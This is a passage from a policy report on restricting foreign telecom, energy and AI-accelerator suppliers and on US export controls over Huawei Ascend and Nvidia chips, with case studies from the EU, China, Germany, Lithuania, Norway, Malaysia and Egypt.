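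Member states have resisted giving the Commission so much power. In May several had reservations about how it would identify high-risk suppliers, and some asked the Council's lawyers to examine the legal basis, according to the Council of the European Union's progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* (Tar, 2026) reported that by July many wanted more national control over politically sensitive decisions. The draft gives mobile operators at most 36 months to remove listed suppliers from key assets, which the Commission expects to cost them €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year over five years. Governments have proposed a more flexible deadline based on the risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline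 to remove risky suppliers*.

In late November 2026, EU governments reportedly dropped the power to designate countries as cybersecurity risks because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Kitson (2026) writes in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* that they would keep the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment. Le Monde Informatique, in *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), likewise expects that Huawei could still face restrictions. But the January draft normally classed a supplier as high-risk because of its country, so the governments now need another basis for most listings. The draft does have an exceptional procedure for a single company whose products pose a significant risk to at least three member states. The European Parliament must also agree to the revision before it becomes law.

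The draft revision could apply to data centres. Its list of critical sectors comes from an existing EU directive that covers cloud providers, commercial data centres and central government, and it mentions cloud computing and semiconductors among the supply chains that may carry risks. However, it lists key assets only for telecom networks. To restrict accelerators, the Commission would need a risk assessment of their supply chain and then a separate decision naming them as key assets. An EU ministry that bought Ascend or Nvidia chips today would therefore face no restriction under the proposal, but it might have to remove them later.

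### China's finding against Micron

In 2023, China's internet regulator spent seven weeks reviewing products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker. On 21 May it announced that they had "relatively serious" security problems and posed a major risk to critical infrastructure, and it told operators of that infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulator didn't identify a product, flaw or incident in the announcement. The restriction depended on both the supplier and where its products would be used, so other Chinese customers could still buy from Micron.

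Memory chips mostly store what other chips send them and have no network connection of their own, so the finding needed more explanation than it received. A real problem is possible, for instance in the firmware of storage drives. But the review came a few months after the United States tightened its chip export controls, and outsiders can't tell a security decision from retaliation without technical evidence. The regulator was similarly vague in its later inquiry into Nvidia's H20.

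The order still hurt Micron's business. Micron said in June 2023 that about half its sales to customers headquartered in China were at risk, or a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the company would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered. China's review rules let a supplier report a reviewer for bias, which is a much weaker protection than a right to see and answer the evidence.

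### What Germany let its operators keep

Germany negotiated with its operators instead of banning a supplier outright. In July 2024 the interior ministry announced agreements with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica on Huawei and ZTE equipment in their 5G networks:

| Part of the 5G network | What happens to Huawei and ZTE components |
|---|---|
| Core, including subscriber data | Gone by the end of 2026 |
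| Management systems for the radio and transport networks | Replaced by the end of 2029 |
| Antennas and other radio hardware | May stay |

The agreements treat each part according to how much damage it could do. Someone who controls a management system can reconfigure or shut down thousands of sites at once, whereas a faulty antenna affects one neighbourhood. The first deadline was also fairly easy to meet, because the operators had already largely chosen other suppliers for their 5G cores.

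A new management system lets the operator decide which commands to send to the antennas, but they still run their maker's firmware and need its updates, so the operator doesn't know everything they might do. If every antenna had the same hidden function or received the same bad update, the damage would spread beyond one neighbourhood.

The ministry described the terms without publishing the contracts, so the public can't see what happens if an operator misses a deadline. Because the operators signed voluntarily, they are unlikely to sue. Huawei and ZTE were not parties to the contracts. Germany has since become stricter. In November 2025 parliament gave the interior ministry broader powers to forbid critical components, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Huawei would have no place in the country's 6G network.

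### Lithuania's remote-control law

A solar plant needs inverters, which turn the current from the panels into the kind the grid uses. Many connect to the internet so that the manufacturer can update and adjust them. A hostile government that could shut down enough of them at once might destabilise the grid.

On 12 November 2024 the Lithuanian parliament voted 79 to one, with six abstentions, to block Chinese companies from the control systems of solar and wind farms, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuanian MPs block Chinese cos from solar, wind farm control systems* (2024). The law applies to solar plants, wind farms and batteries above 100 kilowatts. It bars companies from countries that Lithuania's national security strategy lists as threats, including China, from having access that lets them change a plant's output or turn it on or off. New projects had to comply from May 2025 and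 existing ones by May 2026, according to pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar wind storage devices* (2024). Owners don't have to scrap Chinese equipment but must add safeguards, according to the public broadcaster LRT (2024).

Supporters of such laws soon had more to cite. In the same month as the vote, somebody in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere. The shutdown was linked to a commercial dispute between the Chinese manufacturer Deye and the American company Sol-Ark. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Its anonymous sources didn't name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found, and nobody published a technical report.

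The Deye episode is better evidence of danger than the undocumented radios, because machines stopped working and no hidden radio was needed to stop them. The radios, if the sources were right, might have been innocent leftovers from a design shared with other products. They still matter because a plant owner who put a firewall on the internet cable would have missed them, and Lithuania's law depends on owners knowing about every connection at more than 1,000 sites.

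The 100-kilowatt threshold leaves another gap. The law does not cover ten thousand rooftop systems of 10 kilowatts each, even though their combined capacity is 100 megawatts. The European Solar Manufacturing Council's *Lithuanian Parliament bans remote access of companies from China* welcomed the law and took some credit for raising the issue. The council represents European competitors of the Chinese manufacturers, so it had a commercial interest as well as a security argument.

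### Two buses in a mountain

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested its own equipment before deciding what to restrict. In August 2025 (the date is from a Newsday photo caption), it drove two electric buses into a mine where outside signals couldn't reach them. One was new and made by the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was three years old and made by the Dutch company VDL.

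Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. The connection ran over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card and reached the control system for the battery and power supply, so the manufacturer could in theory stop a bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet. Experts also found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong and other companies used, and the platform's provider fixed them.

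The Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025) went a little further than Ruter's account, saying the test had shown that Yutong could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter described access that would make a shutdown possible, but did not say that anyone had carried one out. Yutong said that it followed local rules and stored its European vehicle data in an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt, but Ruter's main concern was who could send commands to the buses.

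The Dutch VDL bus couldn't receive software updates over the air, but it was also three years older than the Chinese bus, so the difference may reflect age rather than where the manufacturers are based. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* links the risk to over-the-air updates in modern buses generally. A new European bus with such updates would have made a fairer comparison.

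Ruter kept the buses. It found that their critical systems had only one external connection, which made the systems easy to isolate. It began installing a mechanism that delays incoming signals so that staff can examine updates before a bus receives them. It also started developing firewalls and tightened its requirements for future purchases.

### Evidence, cost and appeal

| Case | Basis for the decision | Main cost | How easy it is to check compliance | How a supplier can object |
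|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, telecoms | Ownership and source of components | Fewer suppliers for new equipment | Fairly easy: compare equipment with approvals | Mainly through the courts |
| EU draft of January 2026 | Home state's laws and conduct, then ownership | Replacing equipment in use | Fairly easy for bans, harder for technical conditions | Hearing on ownership, exemption request, EU courts |
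| China, Micron | Unpublished review | Lost sales, new memory suppliers | Fairly easy: check purchases | Report a biased reviewer |
| Germany, 5G | Distrust of two suppliers and the role of each part | New management systems | Hard for outsiders: contracts unpublished | Not a party to the agreements |
| Lithuania, power plants | List of threatening countries | Extra safeguards at each plant | Hard: owners may not know every connection | No assessment of individual companies to contest |
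| Ruter, buses | Test of the product | Isolation equipment and future contract terms | Easy for Ruter, which controls the connection | Negotiation with the buyer |

Only Ruter published a product test as the basis for its decision. The governments relied mostly on who owned the supplier and which state could give it orders. That isn't unreasonable, since testing an antenna can't show what its maker might be ordered to do next year. But a rule that needs no technical evidence also makes it easy to protect domestic industry, and a supplier can do little to prove its innocence. A country that restricts a supplier on these grounds should at least publish its criteria and apply them to every foreign supplier. India has partly done this by writing rules that name no country, but it doesn't publicly explain its individual decisions.

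The rules that cost least to introduce are often the hardest to enforce. An inspector can see whether a Huawei server is in a building, but needs much more skill to confirm that nobody in Shenzhen can access it remotely. Removing equipment becomes expensive when governments delay acting. India avoided most of that expense by applying its rule to new purchases, while the EU draft would make operators replace working equipment that they had bought legally.

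Naming a country also creates diplomatic friction. In June 2026 China demanded at the World Trade Organization that the EU delete or substantially change the provisions on countries and high-risk suppliers, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. But Kitson reports that Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, thinks the governments' retreat could weaken the EU's geopolitical influence. For a smaller country that trades heavily with both China and the United States, avoiding names is probably the better choice.

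### Which rule suits accelerators?

Restricting access is more practical for accelerators than for most of the equipment in these cases, because a ministry can isolate one cluster far more easily than Lithuania's plant owners can find every connection at more than 1,000 sites.

The ministry could copy Ruter's test before placing a large order. It would put one server from each vendor in a shielded room, give it ordinary work, and record every connection the server tried to make and every radio signal it sent. At the prices Epoch AI uses, the eight chips in such a server would cost about $160,000 from Huawei or $320,000 from Nvidia, and they would still work afterwards. The test would treat both vendors alike and catch routine reporting to them, but it would miss a transmitter that stayed silent until later.

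Lithuania's law would still need changes because it applies only to companies from countries the government considers threats, and a state such as Malaysia is unlikely to want to list either China or the United States. A ban on remote control by any foreign vendor would avoid accusing either country. It would also cover American equipment, where the worry is more often a cut-off than theft.

An access rule does least to control the vendor's software updates. Ruter can hold back an update and inspect it, but an accelerator operator often can't read the firmware it is given. If the operator installs the update anyway, the vendor has in effect gained access to the machine without logging in.

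Germany's approach could reduce that dependence without removing the chips. An operator could use its own software to assign work to the cluster and monitor it. It could also buy the gateway and other outside network equipment from companies it trusts more. It would have less choice over the links between the chips, especially with Huawei's larger systems. Leaving the vendor's firmware in place is also a bigger concession than it was for German antennas, because an accelerator has to work on readable data.

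A country can fully protect itself against a supplier's updates only by refusing the supplier, which requires an acceptable alternative. India could do without Huawei because it could buy from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. A country that refuses Huawei's accelerators will probably depend on an American company, whose software it can't fully read either. India's disclosure questions may therefore be more useful to accelerator buyers than its power to refuse, at least until they have more vendors to choose from.

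A government could sensibly start by banning remote control by every foreign vendor, then require disclosure of components, and then replace the parts that have good substitutes. It could reserve exclusion for cases where it couldn't tolerate a bad or missing update. These conditions are easiest to obtain before the purchase. Ruter wants to act now because it expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to isolate. Accelerators could also become harder to isolate if vendors move more checking and monitoring online, so a buyer should get a written commitment that updates, attestation and any software licences will work offline for the life of the machines.

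## What happens to a country that buys Chinese accelerators?

A host country can write its own rules on remote access and updates, but it can't change an American rule that may make the purchase unlawful. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using certain Huawei accelerators anywhere risked breaking American export law. The US appears not to have penalized anyone for using one since then. Even so, Malaysia disowned a Huawei project within days of the warning, and when Huawei chips came up again in Malaysia and Egypt in 2026, the US government responded with rival American offers.

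### The argument in the guidance

The warning is in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), a three-page document dated 13 May. Its argument has five steps:

1. The chip is powerful and comes from a Chinese company. BIS means chips above its control threshold whose developer or manufacturer has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
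2. American rules probably apply to the chip, because its designers used American software or technology, or its factory used machines that derive from American technology. This is the foreign direct product rule.
3. Somebody probably needed an American licence and didn't have one. The need could arise when the designer sent the design files to the factory, when the factory sent back the finished chips, or when certain companies on the Entity List took part in the deal.
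4. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows of an export violation connected with an item to deal in that item. Buying, financing, storing, using, transporting and servicing all count as dealing.
5. Anyone who uses such a chip without permission from BIS therefore risks fines, prison or the loss of access to American exports.

BIS names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as non-exhaustive examples. The newer Ascend 950DT is not among them, but its total processing performance (TPP) is well above the threshold, so the same presumption should apply.

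The Commerce Department first said in its press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world violates" American export controls, whereas BIS wrote in the guidance that use "risks violating" them. Within days the department replaced its sentence with a milder one about alerting industry to the risks, dropping the words "anywhere in the world". The new wording allows for chips with a lawful history, but the warning still applied everywhere because BIS had addressed the guidance to "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad".

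Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) concludes that the guidance, despite its softer wording, amounts to a ban for American and foreign users alike. A buyer can try to overcome the presumption, but the firm expects this to be difficult in practice. The usual license exceptions don't help either, because General Prohibition 10 requires a separate waiver.

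### Who made the dies

The second and third steps are factual claims, and the evidence for them is strongest for chips that contain Taiwanese silicon. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC logic die. TSMC said it had supplied nothing to Huawei since September 2020, when the wider foreign direct product rule took effect. TSMC told American officials about the discovery and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order apparently matched the die. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, but BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

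That March the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported an estimate that TSMC had made more than two million such dies, enough for about a million 910Cs, which use two each. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in the 910C as well.

BIS has a strong case against these dies. TSMC needed an American licence to make chips for Huawei, and nobody has suggested that it had one. It makes little difference to the buyer whether TSMC knew who the real customer was, because a company can break American export rules without realising it. Epoch AI also thinks that some of the memory for the 2026 910Cs was smuggled into China, so a 910C might involve separate export violations for its dies and its memory.

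The evidence is less direct for dies from SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that SMIC had used machines from two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, to make an advanced phone chip for Huawei. If the Ascend factories use similar machines, the rule would cover their output too. A teardown can often show which factory made a die, because each factory's process leaves recognisable structures in the silicon, but it can't show which machines the factory used or which software the designer used.

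If an Ascend 950 contains no foreign dies or memory, BIS can base its claim over the chip only on the machines and design software used to produce it. That would probably be enough today, since very few advanced factories work without American equipment, but the claim will weaken as Chinese factories replace that equipment. To prove that a particular chip was free of American technology, a buyer would need internal records from both Huawei and SMIC, and neither company has much reason to show them to a foreign ministry.

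### What the buyer knows

General Prohibition 10 applies only to someone who has knowledge of a violation, but a ministry may not be safe just because it never asks where its chips came from. American export rules define knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness when a buyer deliberately avoids finding out. BIS has made it much harder for anyone to plead ignorance by stating in its guidance, using the same phrase, that there is a high probability that the chips required a licence.

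A buyer could reasonably object that a general statement about Chinese chips doesn't give it knowledge of the ones in its own server room. The BIS guidance cites no evidence about any individual chip, and BIS can't establish a fact just by asserting it. The objection is stronger for a 950 of unknown manufacture than for a 910C, because TechInsights has published findings about the 910C that any careful buyer would come across.

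BIS advises buyers to ask the supplier to confirm that two authorisations exist, one for sending the production technology to the factory and one for sending the chips back. Huawei almost certainly can't show either, so a ministry that asks will probably receive an answer that increases its legal exposure. The ministry could also apply to BIS for permission, but a refusal would make it even harder for the ministry to claim it didn't know.

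### A sale between two other countries

Huawei could ship accelerators from Shenzhen to a government building in Malaysia without involving any American company, citizen or territory. Crowell & Moring note that BIS asserts only one American connection, the technology behind the chip. States generally accept that a government may regulate conduct on its territory, its own nationals' conduct and some foreign conduct that harms it, but not that goods keep the nationality of the machines that made them.

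The United States has backed down before when allies resisted its export controls. In 1982 it tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, partly on the grounds that the equipment used American technology. The European Community protested that this broke international law, and a Dutch court ordered an American company's Dutch subsidiary to deliver its goods despite the ban. The United States lifted the measures that November. A single medium-sized country would be in a weaker position than those European governments, which were large, close allies acting together.

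The weakness of the claim also matters less than it might seem, because the United States can punish a foreign company without winning in a foreign court, by stopping sales to it. BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against American security or foreign policy interests, even if the company has broken no American law. Crowell & Moring compare this to a "secondary sanction". To come off the list, a company has to petition the same group of agencies that put it on.

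### How far Washington has enforced it

BIS does not appear to have penalised anyone, American or foreign, for using an Ascend chip in any public case. No government has tested the guidance by openly refusing to follow it, as Stan pointed out in September 2026. BIS has aimed its enforcement at suppliers. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives that BIS said were subject to the foreign direct product rule. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the dies.

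The closest precedent for the guidance involves aircraft. In March 2022 BIS published a list of about 100 planes that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of American controls, and warned that refuelling or repairing them anywhere could violate General Prohibition 10. It later added planes from Airbus, a European manufacturer, because they contained enough controlled American parts. BIS could identify each plane by its registration number and cite a specific flight, whereas it presumes that whole product lines of Ascend chips are unlawful, which would make a case against one user harder to prove.

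The lack of penalties is weak evidence that a large purchase would be safe. Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascends abroad without a confirmed deal. BIS may therefore have had very few foreign users to pursue.

### Why a clean inspection doesn't help

The American warning still applies after a clean inspection, whatever a ministry later does with its data. This is because the alleged violation took place before delivery, when somebody moved a design file or a wafer without a licence.

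An audit could even increase the legal risk. If the ministry's laboratory opens a 910C and recognises a TSMC die, the ministry has direct evidence that somebody probably broke American law. India's questions about where critical components come from would have a similar effect. A buyer needs the answers to judge whether it can get spare parts, but the same answers count against it under General Prohibition 10.

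Inspectors have some protection, because BIS says it won't pursue anyone who obtains one of these chips "solely for the purpose of technical analysis or evaluation", such as destructive testing. But the purpose must be to determine the technical capabilities of "an individual IC" (integrated circuit). A search for a hidden trojan might qualify, although BIS doesn't mention security. A ministry that tests 280 chips from an order and runs the other 1,728 would struggle to argue that it bought them solely for analysis. The exemption therefore suits a research laboratory studying a few chips better than an evaluation centre attached to a working system.

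Only a licence or waiver from BIS, proof that American rules don't apply to the particular chips, or a change in US policy could resolve the legal problem, and the host country controls none of these.

### China's reply

The guidance came out one day after the United States and China announced a truce in their tariff war. On 19 May China's commerce ministry complained that Washington had changed the wording of its press release but kept a discriminatory measure. Two days later the ministry warned that any organisation or individual who implemented the American measure, or helped to, might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

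That 2021 law forbids people and organisations to carry out foreign restrictions that discriminate against Chinese companies, and allows an injured company to sue in a Chinese court. The government can also freeze an offender's assets in China, refuse visas and forbid Chinese organisations to do business with the offender.

If Telekom Malaysia asked a Malaysian bank to finance a Huawei cluster, the bank could therefore have trouble with either the American or the Chinese government. If it lends, it is "financing" an item that BIS presumes to be in violation of American export controls. If it refuses and cites the American guidance, Huawei might sue, and Beijing might punish the bank's business in China. In practice, the American risk is usually greater for a bank, because it depends far more on dollar payments and American correspondent banks than on its Chinese branches. A manufacturer that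 sells most of its goods in China might be more concerned about the Chinese risk.

The bank's safest course is to refuse for another reason, such as cost or a lack of trained engineers, and not to mention the guidance in its letter. Neither government could easily prove the bank's real motive. Officials in Kuala Lumpur regard their choice of chips as purely commercial, according to InternetUA's translation of Bloomberg's September report. That may be true, but it also spares them from saying that they are obeying or defying Washington.

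A host government could try to protect its companies with a blocking law that forbids them to follow foreign sanctions, as the EU did in 1996 when the United States targeted trade with Cuba and Iran. Such laws don't stop the foreign power from punishing a company, so many companies quietly comply with the foreign rule anyway. Malaysia has long said that it recognises only United Nations sanctions, but in November 2026 it told data centres to comply with American chip restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with that position.

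### Malaysia's first attempt and its second

On 19 May 2025, six days after the guidance, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first in its region to run Huawei's Ascend servers at national scale, with 3,000 units in place by 2026. The next day her office told Bloomberg that it was withdrawing her remarks about Huawei, without saying why. The trade ministry then said the project was a private venture that the government had neither developed nor endorsed. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

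The timing suggests that the American warning mattered, particularly since a White House adviser had publicly drawn attention to the announcement. But Malaysia gave up only an announcement, not a working system, and it isn't clear that anyone had chips to deliver.

Later that year the government put 2 billion ringgit into its 2026 budget for a sovereign AI cloud, and in September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards the 910C. Stan notes that nobody had signed anything, and that Malaysia would be the first foreign government to choose Chinese accelerators openly over American ones. The government was considering the older chip because the 950 series was still in limited production. Legally, this was the worse choice, since BIS has named the 910C and independent researchers have found TSMC dies in it.

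The government didn't distance itself from Huawei this time. The day after Bloomberg's report, the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, welcomed the company's plan to train 30,000 Malaysians in AI and develop 200 local partners over three years, according to Xinhua's *China-Malaysia partnership keeps AI goals on track, says official* (2026).

Washington then intervened at a higher level in late October, when the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, telephoned Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim to ask for a role for American companies, Free Malaysia Today reports. Sweden's Ericsson had won the contract for Malaysia's second 5G network, and Malaysia had then made room in it for Huawei. According to 凤凰网, Rubio argued that equal treatment meant making room for American companies too. He proposed a group led by IBM that included Nvidia and Amazon's cloud division.

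On 18 November Anwar and President Trump announced that their countries would cooperate. The United States intended to provide $50 million in financing, along with technical help and training, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026). That is about a tenth of the project's budget.

The two governments described the deal differently. The White House said an American consortium would build a sovereign cloud for the Malaysian government (Stan, *'Whoever wins SI wins'*, 2026). Malaysia's communications regulator spoke only of "potential participation" by American companies (The Business Times, *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*, 2026). It said Malaysia would decide on design, procurement and operation, and that the data would remain in Malaysia's "possession, custody and control". The American CLOUD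 Act uses almost the same words to define the data a provider must hand over, so the regulator's promise could be hard to keep if Amazon operated the second system.

By December, American pressure had led Malaysia to prepare an American system alongside the Chinese one. Malaysian officials weren't happy about the request but planned to accommodate it, according to 凤凰网. Rubio's reported argument doesn't fit well with the guidance, because a government that considered every Ascend chip unlawful would be unlikely to ask for equal space beside them. Perhaps Washington preferred a share of the project to a legal fight, or raised the legal problem in private.

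The Chinese half still carries legal risk, which could spread to the American half. General Prohibition 10 covers anyone who services a tainted item. If the two systems shared a network, a monitoring tool or a maintenance team, IBM's lawyers would probably want to know whether its engineers were helping to run Ascends. Malaysia could reduce this problem by giving each system its own staff, contracts and gateway, but it would then pay for many things twice.

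### Egypt's tender

In August 2026, Huawei offered Egypt's government 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for a cloud to train AI models, and another 600 chips for two clusters to run them. The 600 would be either the same chips or older 910Bs, and Huawei proposed to build everything within 12 months, according to Stan. The data centres were for military, surveillance and other government work, according to الاقتصادية's *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك*.

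If all 2,008 chips were 950DTs, they would cost about $40 million at the price Epoch AI assumes and have the peak 4-bit speed of about 300 Nvidia B300s. Huawei would gain a customer that it could show to other governments. It has been short of chips to sell abroad. Stan reports that when Huawei approached buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in 2025, it offered its second-best model because it was making too few 910Cs. The head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business has said that the company is studying whether to sell the 950DT there too.

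Egypt's choice of the last 600 chips has legal consequences. BIS has named the 910B, and TechInsights has found a TSMC die in one. Ordering the 950 for all three clusters would therefore leave BIS with less published evidence, but it wouldn't remove the presumption.

The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a competing bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo. Xi arrived on 1 September and agreed with Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah al-Sissi, to "expand cooperation" on AI and technology, according to Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*. As the title indicates, Lee judged that the Americans had done better in that contest. It is unclear whether Egypt has signed a contract for the tender.

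### Legal exposure and practical pressure

In both countries the US government competed for the contract, and there is no public sign that it threatened to prosecute anyone. A government considering an Ascend purchase should therefore distinguish between the legal action the US might take and what American officials, banks and companies can do without it.

| Who is involved | Legal exposure under the guidance | Pressure that needs no proven violation |
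|---|---|---|
| The host government | Buying and using are both forbidden, but a foreign state is a difficult defendant | Trade talks, aid, rival offers |
| The operator, such as Telekom Malaysia | Fines and loss of access to American exports | Entity List, delayed licences for Nvidia chips |
| A local bank | Financing is forbidden | American partner banks may ask questions or withdraw |
| An American cloud or engineering company | Servicing is forbidden, and US courts can easily reach it | It may refuse to work near the system |

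The pressure has grown as Malaysia's data centre industry has come to depend on American chips. The industry has attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne, about 200 times the budget of the sovereign cloud. Malaysia already requires permits for sending American AI chips abroad, and the US rule of November 2026 gave its operators another reason to stay on good terms with Washington. When the United States added seven more companies to the Entity List that month, Malaysia urged its data centres to cut ties with them (Goh, 2026, *US AI chip blacklist*). The episode is a warning even if those companies weren't using Ascends, because it showed how quickly a listed company can lose its local partners.

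Banks can react before any regulator does. The lenders who paused the $480 million loan for a Malaysian site in November were worried about Nvidia chips, which at least have a lawful route to a licence, while an Ascend cluster has no comparable route. The profit on such a loan is much smaller than the cost of an American investigation, so a cautious bank may refuse to lend even if its lawyers think BIS would lose the case. A government that pays from its own budget, as Malaysia plans to, can avoid the banks, but its contractors still need them.

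Trade and aid give the United States further leverage, which it can use without mentioning General Prohibition 10. Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025 that included promises to cooperate on export controls. Egypt has long received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, and Huawei's data centres would partly serve the Egyptian armed forces.

Countries can bargain over this pressure more easily than over a legal ban. Malaysia obtained $50 million and kept its Chinese system, and Egypt attracted interest from three large American companies by considering a modest order from Huawei. A country with little American investment and no need for Nvidia chips would risk less by buying Ascends, but Washington would also have less reason to make it an offer.

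A buyer's exposure continues after delivery, because storing, using and servicing the chips each count as a separate dealing. Washington could ignore a purchase in 2026 and object in 2029, when the ministry's records depended on the system and changing supplier would be expensive. A government that goes ahead should keep its models and software able to run on another vendor's chips, and should put the Ascend system in a company that doesn't also run the national telephone network. BIS could still list that company's parent, but the separation would make an accidental cut-off of unrelated services less likely.

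## What must a country accept to host American accelerators?

American conditions still apply to Nvidia accelerators after delivery, even when a country owns them lawfully, and since 19 November 2026 the conditions have also covered who may rent the chips. A new US rule requires licences for many data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, unless the recipient is American. As an interim final rule, it took effect immediately, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

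### Renting a chip instead of buying it

The US Bureau of Industry and Security used to hold that its export rules didn't cover computing power supplied through the cloud. It gave this advice in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import an Nvidia H100 could therefore rent one in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

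The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of that route. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre in any country will use their chips to give "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. The bureau will decide applications case by case. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), summed across all the chips involved (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

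An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The B300's TPP is 54,000.

| | H100 (2022) | B300 (current) |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | about 15,800 | 54,000 |
| 12,000,000 ÷ TPP | about 760 | about 222 |
| Eight-chip servers needed to pass the threshold | 95 | 28 |

At the price Epoch AI uses, 223 B300s would cost about $8.9 million. Training the most capable models takes far more chips than that, so the rule also applies to customers with much smaller projects.

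An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between buildings that work as one system. If it gave a Chinese company 120 B300s in Johor and another 120 in Kuala Lumpur, and the two sites shared their workload, the total would be 240 × 54,000, or almost 13 million. The rule also applies to later changes of use. If a data centre bought chips for a Malaysian bank in 2027 and leased them to a Chinese start-up in 2029, it would need a licence for the lease. Morrison Foerster say this holds even if the company that has the chips by then took no part in the original sale.

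Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so a slow decision in Washington could hurt an operator that applied promptly. Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice may therefore have to describe in its application past business whose legality is now disputed.

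BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed. ByteDance could probably rent chips in Malaysia to run TikTok's feed, but the operator renting them out would need a licence if ByteDance used them to train a chatbot. The same chips can do both jobs, and an operator that leases out whole servers usually can't see what its customer is running. To rely on the exemption, the operator would have to trust the customer or monitor it more closely than an ordinary cloud contract allows.

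### Five countries and an American exception

The second part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the White House. A company is exempt if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files reports. These are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

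If Telekom Malaysia and Amazon each ordered 1,000 B300s for neighbouring buildings in Johor, Telekom Malaysia's supplier would have to apply for a licence and might wait months, while Amazon's supplier could ship the chips and report them. The difference makes sense from Washington's point of view, because American courts can easily reach Amazon if its chips go missing. It is awkward for Malaysia because the quickest way to get Nvidia chips into the country is to let an American company run them, and that company is subject to the CLOUD Act.

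BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the export control system. People and companies involved in the evasion could go on the Entity List or face a temporary export ban. Import restrictions are the most unusual penalty, because they could hurt exporters with no connection to chips, such as those selling furniture or palm oil. Even a government that catches most smugglers may not know whether US officials think it has done enough.

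The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Stan quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written. A host country that wants the rule changed may therefore need to persuade the White House as well as the export officials it usually deals with.

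### Customer checks and trusted data centres

The rule requires data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. If a Singapore start-up wants to rent 800 H100s, the operator has to find out who owns it, which might mean tracing ownership through a Cayman Islands holding company to a company in Hangzhou. The operator also has to ask whether the start-up will use the chips itself or sublet them, because the rule covers indirect access too.

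The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, also requires the company receiving the chips to screen its customers to prevent "unauthorized remote access". The demand for customer checks is therefore not a sign of special distrust towards Southeast Asia.

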